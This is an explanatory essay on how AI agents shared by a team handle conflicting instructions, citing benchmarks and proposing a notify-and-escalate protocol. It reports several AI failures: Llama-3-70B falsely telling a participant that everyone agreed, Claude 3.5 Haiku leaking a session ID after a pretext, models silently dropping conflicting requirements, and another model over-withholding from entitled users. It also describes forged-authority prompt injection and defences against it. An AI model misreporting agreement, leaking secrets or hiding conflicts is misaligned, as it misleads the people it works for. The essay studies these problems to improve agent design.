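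Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for utility, so it protected secrets partly by withholding them from people who were entitled to them. GLM-5.3 did better on the two measures combined, scoring 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for utility.

Models can also follow the wording of a restriction but miss its purpose. In one conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an unauthorised request for access to a vault. After the user invented a pretext, it revealed a confidential session ID while still claiming that access was prohibited. An agent with a secret instruction from Ana might refuse to show it to Ben, then describe it to him when explaining its refusal.

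The effect of having other users present varied by model. When Yang and colleagues reran the conversations with only one user speaking, Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy declined about a third as much as it had in the group. But GPT-5.2, which leaked nothing in the group, leaked in 32% of conversations when alone with the attacker.

The meeting task gives the strongest evidence that models have difficulty following several people. The agent has to find a time that suits everyone who must attend, and the best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1% of cases. Yang and colleagues then kept every calendar and requirement the same but had a single organiser speak for all the participants. Success rose by 15 to 32 points for all four models tested this way, so most of the difficulty must have come from dealing with several speakers.

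In one failure on this task, Llama-3-70B reported agreement instead of disclosing a conflict. A participant called Rupert had told the model that he couldn't meet at 10:30 on Wednesday because of critical system maintenance. The model announced that everyone had agreed on that time, and assured Rupert that it worked for him too.

### What Muses-Bench leaves out

Muses-Bench uses invented employees, and another model plays them in the confidentiality and meeting tasks. When Yang and colleagues replaced that model with a weaker one, meeting success fell by 3 to 28 points, so the meeting score partly depends on which model plays the employees. Human reviewers rated 60 cases from these two tasks and mostly found them plausible, but they did not review the conflicting instructions.

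In the conflict task, the model receives every request at once and gives one answer, so Ben cannot insist and Ana cannot object. The agent also cannot discover the conflict halfway through the work, as it would on the Monday in the example. The ranking is fixed in advance, and Yang and colleagues present it as a setting of the test rather than a recommendation. A company where Ana and Ben are equals would have no such ranking to give the agent.

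The scoring does not reward a model for telling anyone about a conflict. The model lists the requests it refuses, but this list goes to the scoring program, and nobody checks whether the engineer learns that his request failed or why. A model could therefore get full marks without telling any overruled employee that their request was refused. Yang and colleagues recognise part of this gap and suggest that future tests check whether an assistant gives consistent, understandable reasons for accepting or refusing each request.

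### Harness-MU

One response is to take the decision away from the model. In June 2026, Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, described software that surrounds a model and enforces the rules from outside, without retraining it. It has four parts:

- The Gatekeeper, an ordinary program, records each user's authority and permissions before the model writes anything.
- The Mediator, a call to the model, plans what to do for each user. It can follow a request, follow part of it or defer it.
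- The Workers are further calls to the model, one per user. Each sees only its own user's request and conversation, plus the relevant part of the plan.
- The ComplianceChecker, another ordinary program, inspects each reply. It replaces a reply that contains a secret with a stock refusal, and sends back one that misses a requirement for revision.

Suppose a senior user wants a letter to end with "Yours sincerely", one junior user wants "Best regards", and another junior user wants at least three bullet points. The first two requests conflict, so the Mediator follows the senior user and defers the request for "Best regards". It can keep the bullet points, which conflict with neither request.

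Fan and colleagues used two parts of Muses-Bench to compare Harness-MU with the original arrangement, in which one agent handles all users. Both arrangements used the same four models.

| Model | Accuracy under conflict, one agent | Accuracy under conflict, Harness-MU | Authorised users served, one agent | Authorised users served, Harness-MU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.0% | 97.4% | 59.7% | 98.9% |
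| Qwen3.6-35B | 85.1% | 95.8% | 71.5% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.1% | 92.3% | 69.7% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 30.9% | 78.1% | 25.7% | 58.9% |

Harness-MU also scored 100% for privacy with all four models, while the single agent scored between 92.6% and 100%. Harness-MU used far more text in total because each user has a separate Worker. But the Workers run at the same time, and with DeepSeek, Harness-MU took 11% less time than the single agent.

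The comparison somewhat favors Harness-MU. Its ComplianceChecker uses the same programs that score the answers, so a failing reply gets another attempt before scoring, while the single agent gets no such retry. These corrections account for 4.8 of DeepSeek's 10.4 points of improvement under conflict, but only 6.5 of GPT-4.1 nano's 47.2. The perfect privacy score has a similar explanation. The program searches only for exact matches to a list of secret strings, ignoring capitalization, so a reply that hinted at a salary without stating it could presumably get through.

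Harness-MU improves how conflicts are resolved but discloses little to users. Each Worker's instructions forbid it to mention any other user. If the Mediator has deferred a request, the Worker writes a short reply that acknowledges the request and defers to higher-priority users. Ben would learn that somebody outranks him, but not that Ana wants the list frozen until the auditors have seen it. He therefore couldn't suggest putting the new prices in a separate copy, which might suit them both. Nothing requires the software to tell Ana that Ben asked for a change. The main accuracy score under conflict also counts only replies to the users with the highest authority, so a useless reply to Ben wouldn't lower it.

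This silence can protect secrets, which an agent may give away if it freely explains one user's instructions to another. The US Navy's exception for secret orders is narrower, because the officer withholds the order but still reports the conflict.

### Detecting a conflict without mentioning it

He and colleagues measured detection and disclosure of contradictions separately. They wrote 100 requests for emails, stories, plans and similar texts, added several requirements to each, and then inserted contradictions. One request asked for an email with exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

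The researchers first asked models directly whether a request contained a contradiction. When each faulty request had one contradiction, the average F1 was 87.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 91.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 84.9% for GPT-4o. The researchers then gave models the contradictory requests without asking about contradictions. With one or two contradictions, GPT-4o wrote the text in 97.5% of cases, satisfying some of the requirements and not mentioning the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the problem in 45% of cases. It asked the user what to do in 36% of all cases, and made its own choice and explained it in the other 9%.

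A model that can find a contradiction when asked may not look for one when its task is to write an email, so the gap between these results does not prove that the models noticed the contradictions and kept quiet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned contradictions in 32% of requests that had one or two, and in 64% of those that had five or six, so some of the silence probably comes from overlooking them. Either way, the user receives an email with no sign that anything is missing.

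Laddha and colleagues found even less disclosure in their more recent test. In every combination of model and reasoning setting, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged. This figure excludes replies in which the model stopped to ask, and it relies on a search for key phrases, which can miss unusual wording. Even if the true figure were several times higher, most replies that followed one instruction would still not disclose the conflict.

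Neither team tested conflicting instructions from two people. All the contradictions in *ConInstruct* come from one user, who can see the whole request and could spot the problem. Ben couldn't, because he never saw Ana's message. Disclosing a conflict therefore matters more when users share an agent, but it is also harder because the agent has to work out whom to tell.

Prompting models to point out contradictions makes them catch more, but it also causes false alarms. A study by He and colleagues added a prompt that asked models to check for contradictions and request clarification. GPT-4o then asked for clarification on 96% of the requests with one contradiction, up from 1%. But it also did so on 40% of the requests that had none, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 28%. Suppose ten in every hundred instructions to a team's agent conflict with an earlier one. At GPT-4o's rates, the team would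 get about ten justified warnings and 36 false ones, and Ana and Ben would probably soon stop reading them.

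## How would the military rule work for an AI agent shared by a team?

Harness-MU settles a conflict between Ana and Ben by ranking them, and it gives the lower-ranked person almost no information about the other. The reporting rule instead requires disclosure and leaves the decision to a person. A shared agent could follow a version of this rule as a disclosure protocol, a fixed procedure for telling the people concerned that their instructions conflict. A brief search found no earlier proposal to base such a protocol on military regulations, and no product that carries out all of its steps. The protocol below is adapted from the regulations by analogy and is untested.

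### What existing products already do

Claude Tag, an Anthropic product in public beta, puts a shared Claude agent into a team's channels on the workplace chat service Slack. According to Anthropic's *how it works*, anyone in a channel can redirect a task that a colleague started by replying in its thread. Anthropic's *good habits* encourages people to do this, under the heading "Share control". The colleague can see the reply by opening the thread, and if someone presses the Stop button, Claude posts a line naming that person. But a colleague who has moved on to other work may not check the thread, and so may miss the change.

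The same product follows nearly the opposite rule when a task uses one person's own tools, such as a calendar or an email account. Under Anthropic's *personal connectors*, Claude should take direction only from the person who asked, and treat other people's messages in the thread as information. *Claude Tag*, a page of personal notes on the product, dates this feature to 24 September 2026. The difference makes sense because everyone knows whose calendar it is, while it is less obvious who controls a report that five people are writing.

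Claude Tag may also pause when people disagree. In a Hacker News discussion started by the user adocomplete, an unnamed commenter who wrote as one of the product's makers said that the software distinguishes the person who started a conversation from people who join later. The commenter also said that Claude waits for a resolution when they disagree about an approach. That would be close to one step of the protocol, but the comment is unverified and describes what the makers have noticed, not the results of a test.

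Other agents are designed to stop and ask when instructions conflict. *User as Code* (2026) describes a prototype that manages a woman's finances. Her mother and her husband name different banks for the same $15,000 payment to her mother. A short program compares the two pending transfers, blocks the payment and asks the woman to verify it. This case is fairly easy, because the money is hers and she can overrule both relatives.

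Companies that sell agents for workplaces give similar advice. Viktor, which sells an "AI employee", recommends a page of written rules for conflicts between teams. If no rule fits, the agent should ask, and whoever owns the disputed definition decides. WorkOS, a software company, recommends writing down whose requests an agent honours and who can override them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends that a separate arbiter settle conflicts between software agents by applying stored rules, such as an order of priority for a scarce resource.

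This advice mostly covers which instruction to follow. The reporting rule would also require the agent to warn a person whose instruction is about to displace someone else's, and to tell the person whose instruction is displaced.

### The protocol step by step

1. Record every instruction, with the name of the person who gave it, the time, what it covers, when it ends and what authority the person has over that work.
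2. Before acting on a new instruction, compare it with the ones that are still open.
3. If the new instruction would undo, delay or change an earlier one, tell the person giving it what would be lost, and ask whether to go ahead.
4. If that person confirms and has authority over the disputed work, go ahead.
5. Promptly tell the person who gave the earlier instruction what changed and who decided.
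6. If the person giving the new instruction lacks that authority, or nobody knows who has it, pause the disputed part, tell both people and ask their common superior. Continue with everything else.

The warning, the confirmation and the report come from article 1024. Continuing with undisputed work comes from the Pentagon's model agreement on dual-status commanders. The military rules have no steps for recording and comparing instructions, because Petty Officer Diaz could do both in her head.

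Each instruction in the record needs an end date. Without one, the agent would keep warning people about a freeze that everyone has forgotten. The record also needs to include the source of each person's authority. Yang and colleagues recommend deriving authority from explicit policy that people can audit, such as ownership, delegation or consent, and letting users contest the agent's decisions. They warn that ranking people by seniority alone could reinforce existing power imbalances. "Owns the quarterly report" is therefore a better entry than "senior manager".

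Each notice can be short:

| Notice | Recipient | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The person giving the later instruction | "At [time], [name] asked for [task] until [end]. Your request would [undo, delay or change] it, so [consequence]. Should it still go ahead?" |
| Confidential warning | The same person, if the earlier instruction is private | "Another instruction prevents this. Its details are confidential. [Name] can decide and has your request." |
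| Report | The person who gave the earlier instruction | "At [time], [name] changed [task] after a warning about your instruction. [What changed.] The old version is at [link]. Reply to dispute this." |
| Referral | The common superior, with a copy to both people | "[Name] wants [task]. [Name] wants [other task]. Both are impossible because [reason]. Please choose by [time]. Until then, [what stays as it is]." |
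| Closing notice | Both people | "[Name] chose [task] at [time]. The other request is [cancelled, or resumes at a stated time]." |

*ClashBench* (2026), a test of agents that need a resource already in use, has a good standard for such messages. An agent gets credit for reporting a conflict only if it explains the concrete conflict and its consequence in a message the user can see. Hidden reasoning and raw tool output do not count. "Conflict detected, proceed?" would fail because it omits what would be lost.

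The notice also has to arrive as a new message. Claude Tag shows its progress on a checklist that it edits in place. According to Anthropic, Slack sends no notification when a message is edited, so a warning added to that checklist could go unread for hours.

### A frozen report and a late correction

Suppose Maya manages the finance team and owns its quarterly report. At noon she tells the agent not to change the report until she presents it to the board at 15:00, because her slides use its figures. At 13:00 Tom asks the agent to replace the sales figures, because a large customer has returned an order.

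#### Tom is Maya's superior

If Tom runs the division and its rules let him change any of its reports, the protocol works much as it does in the Navy. The agent sends him this warning: "At 12:00, Maya asked for the quarterly report to stay unchanged until 15:00. Your request would change three figures, so her slides would no longer match the report. Do you still want me to make the changes?"

Tom may not have known about the slides. He could ask for a separate correction sheet, which would leave the report alone and end the conflict. If he confirms his order instead, the agent saves the noon version, changes the figures and freezes the report again. By 13:05 it has told Maya which figures changed and that Tom decided. She has almost two hours to correct her slides or argue with him.

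Diaz might be too busy to call the engineer officer, but with an agent, an ordinary program can send Maya's report automatically whenever the figures change. The team would not have to rely on the model to send it.

Tom's title alone should not be enough. If he runs a different division, he may outrank Maya and still have no authority over her report. The agent should then treat him as it would a peer.

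#### Tom is Maya's peer

Now suppose Tom manages the sales team, and he and Maya both report to Rosa. He reads the warning and confirms. The agent now knows that he still wants the change, but not whether he has the authority to order it.

The operations officer and the engineer officer on Diaz's ship were also equals, and the later order prevailed there. But both had legal authority over Diaz, and a regulation set out in advance which order would stand. Tom has no authority over Maya's report, and no regulation gives his request priority. Insisting is also easier for Tom, who only has to press a button, than for an officer, who has to overrule a sailor in person and may have to explain himself to the captain. If Tom's confirmation were enough, Maya could reverse the change a minute later by pressing the same button, and the last-speaker objection would fully apply.

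So the agent leaves the report alone, prepares the new figures in a separate copy and asks Rosa to decide: "Tom wants corrected sales figures in the quarterly report. Maya wants the report unchanged until 15:00. I can't do both, because the corrections would change the report. Please choose by 14:30. Until then, the report stays as it is." Meanwhile, the agent can update the sales team's own dashboard, which Maya's instruction does not cover.

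Maya gets a copy, and many conflicts would probably end there. She asked for the freeze so that her slides would match the report, not to show the board wrong figures. Once she knows about the returned order, she may well lift the freeze herself.

The best general reply to this objection is to settle who has authority before a conflict arises, as Viktor and WorkOS advise. A company could also have the agent follow the later instruction when peers disagree about small changes that are easy to reverse. Neither measure covers every conflict. For example, if Tom owns the sales figures and Maya owns the report that contains them, both would have authority under a list of owners.

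Rosa may also be on a plane until the evening. Pausing is then no longer neutral, because the report stays frozen and Maya gets her way because she spoke first. The company can choose a different default, but any default favours somebody. The protocol offers no good solution when two peers disagree, their common superior can't be reached and the deadline is close.

#### Maya's instruction is confidential

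Suppose instead that Maya froze the report because the company's lawyers are investigating whether someone in sales falsified the figures. The ordinary warning would tell Tom about the investigation, or at least who had frozen the report, just as he was asking to change the evidence.

The confidential warning follows article 1024's exception for secret orders. Tom learns that another instruction prevents the change and who can decide, but not the instruction's purpose. He still knows that somebody has restricted the report, and he may guess who if few people could have done so.

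If the existence of the freeze is also secret, the agent could reply that changes to finished reports need approval. This hides the freeze only if the agent gives the same reply about every finished report, frozen or not. Keeping one secret would then require everyone to wait for approval before changing a finished report. The agent should not invent a technical fault, because Tom might spend an hour trying to get it fixed and would have reason to distrust the agent's later notices.

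Maya can make this easier by saying, when she gives the instruction, whether the agent may disclose its contents, only its existence, or neither. Similarly, article 0907 lets captains of diverted ships disclose their orders only as far as those orders permit. A program should then fill in the warning using only the details Maya has permitted. The model talking to Tom should never receive the reason for the freeze, because models sometimes reveal a secret while refusing to share it.

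The protocol should depart from the Navy's rule on who decides. The argument for letting the officer who insists get his way is that he has heard about both tasks, but the rule applies even when he hasn't seen the secret order. Tom hasn't heard about both tasks, even if he is Maya's boss. A confidential conflict should therefore go to someone who is allowed to know about both instructions, such as the head of the legal department.

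Secrecy also makes conflicts harder to detect. According to Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, what Claude learns in a private channel never appears in the wider workspace. If Maya orders the freeze in a private legal channel, Claude cannot leak it to Tom in a public one, but it also cannot notice that his request conflicts with it. A separate checker could read both instructions and return only "no conflict" or the name of the person who decides. But Tom could then request one small change after another and use the replies to work out what the freeze covers. Limiting what the checker returns reduces leaks, but a team cannot have both complete secrecy and complete detection.

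### When neither instruction came first

Maya and Tom might both write at 13:00, or the agent might finish a long task and read both messages together. The timestamps would probably differ by a few seconds, but which message came first would mean nothing, because neither Maya nor Tom knew about the other's request.

A reasonable fix is to treat an instruction as earlier only if the agent had acknowledged it before the other person sent theirs. Otherwise, the agent sends both people the same notice and follows whoever has authority over the disputed work. If both or neither have that authority, it asks Rosa.

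The case for letting the later person decide alone seems weaker when an agent can message both people at once. Diaz had five minutes and was already talking to the operations officer, whereas the agent can reach Maya as quickly as Tom. The best reason to let Tom decide anyway is that Maya may not read the message promptly. He is at his keyboard, while she may be rehearsing her presentation. If the change can wait, the agent could give her ten minutes to object before it acts. That would add a short delay but improve on the naval rule, which tells the first officer only after the decision.

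Parallel sessions are a more practical problem. In Claude Tag, each thread has its own session, and Anthropic says sessions do not share state directly. A session can read the channel's history, but when someone mentions Claude partway through a thread, it receives only a window of that thread's messages. Maya could tell Claude to freeze the report in one thread while Tom tells it to change the report in another, and each session might have only one of the two instructions.

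The sessions therefore need a common record, and each session needs to check it and add its instruction in a single step that no other program can interrupt. Databases already work this way. Otherwise, one session could check the record for Maya at the same moment as another checks it for Tom. Both would find no conflict and add their instructions, and Tom's session would change the report. With a single step, whichever session goes second finds the other's entry.

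Version numbers give further protection. If Tom's session starts from version 7 of the report, the software accepts its change only if the report and its restrictions are still at version 7. Maya's freeze would have made it version 8, so the software would reject the change and the session would have to check the record again. Programmers have used both techniques for decades, and they answer this objection well for conflicts over one document.

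The techniques do not help when the conflicting orders involve different objects. For example, Tom might ask another session to email the new figures straight to the board, which would ruin Maya's presentation without changing her report. Only a person or model that understands why she froze the report could recognise the conflict, and models often fail to mention contradictions even within a single request.

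The record can also be out of date. If Maya deletes the reply in which she ordered the freeze, she may think she has withdrawn the order. According to Anthropic, Claude isn't notified when a reply is deleted and keeps the version it has already read. Tom would then receive a warning about the deleted order. The warning names Maya, so he can ask her whether the freeze still applies.

### Forged authority

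The protocol works only if the agent can identify who is speaking. Tom could write "Maya says this is fine", or paste in a document containing a sentence that looks like her approval. Hidden or misleading text of this kind is called prompt injection. If the model receives everyone's words in one user message, it has little to distinguish Maya's consent from someone else's claim that she consented.

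Fan and colleagues tested a related trick, in which users falsely claimed permission to see restricted information. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the single agent, between 85% and 99% of unauthorised users learned nothing restricted, depending on which of three formats the prompt used to mark each speaker's name. With Harness-MU, which takes permissions from a declared policy rather than from the conversation, no unauthorised user learned anything restricted in any format. This evidence for the protocol is indirect, because these users wanted information and were not trying to reverse a colleague's instruction.

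The same approach should work for consent. The software identifies each person by their login and counts Maya's approval only if it comes from her own account. It also needs a record of what each person may decide. In Claude Tag, an administrator sets access for the whole channel, so a member who cannot open a code repository may still be able to ask Claude to read it. Anthropic plans to add checks on the individual user's permissions. Until then, a team would have to keep its own list of who controls what.

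A login does not help if someone has stolen Maya's password. The agent's report to the earlier person can also reveal the theft, provided it reaches her by another route as well, such as a text message. If Maya reads that she lifted the freeze at 13:02 when she did not, she knows something is wrong. The report comes too late if the action cannot be reversed, so the agent should ask for confirmation by the second route before it deletes a file or sends money. The protocol has no defence against an intruder who controls both routes.

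### Too many warnings

People who receive frequent warnings tend to stop paying attention to them, which is known as alert fatigue. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where software warns doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), a review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. Many of those decisions were probably right, because the software also warned about minor or irrelevant risks.

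Jessica Ancker and colleagues found in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017) that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in a patient's visit. The effect may differ in an office. Tom knows more about his own request than a doctor may know about an unfamiliar drug, but he also has less at stake, which could make him quicker to dismiss a warning.

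Confirming warnings out of habit is a bigger problem for the protocol than for most software, because a confirmation is supposed to show that someone has considered both instructions. If Tom does this, the agent has a record of his consent but no evidence that he thought about Maya's presentation.

A more sensitive checker can do worse, as in this invented example. Suppose a team gives its agent 200 instructions a day, and ten of them conflict with earlier ones. The sensitive checker catches nine of the ten but raises 19 false alarms, while the strict checker catches six and raises four false alarms. Suppose people properly read 30% of the warnings when there are many and 90% when there are few.

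| Illustrative figures for one day | Sensitive checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| Real conflicts caught | 9 | 6 |
| False alarms | 19 | 4 |
| Total warnings | 28 | 10 |
| Share of warnings that people read properly | 30% | 90% |
| Real conflicts that someone considers | About 3 | About 5 |

The strict checker misses four conflicts, but people still consider more conflicts with it than with the sensitive checker. This result depends on the assumed reading rates. The sensitive checker would do better if people read more than 60% of its warnings.

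The obvious remedy is to send fewer notices. When a change is easy to undo and nobody is relying on the old version, the agent could skip the warning and list the change in a daily summary. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes a manager who taught his agents to batch their questions, repeat the key context and limit how many things each person sees at once. Some people at Anthropic have an agent whose only job is to decide which messages to pass on. This advice comes from the company's experience with a product it sells and does not include measurements of whether people read more as a result.

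Batching also conflicts with the duty to report promptly. If Maya learns about the new figures in a summary at 17:00, the board will already have seen slides that don't match the report. The agent should send a notice immediately if the recipient could still change the outcome before the next summary. Other notices can wait for the summary, such as one telling Maya that Tom had reworded a paragraph due for review next week.

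Only a trial could show whether people would still read the urgent notices after six months. A team could count how often people confirm within a second or two, and how often a warning leads someone to withdraw or change a request. If Tom has confirmed forty warnings in a row without changing anything, he may have stopped reading them, or his requests may be unusually important.
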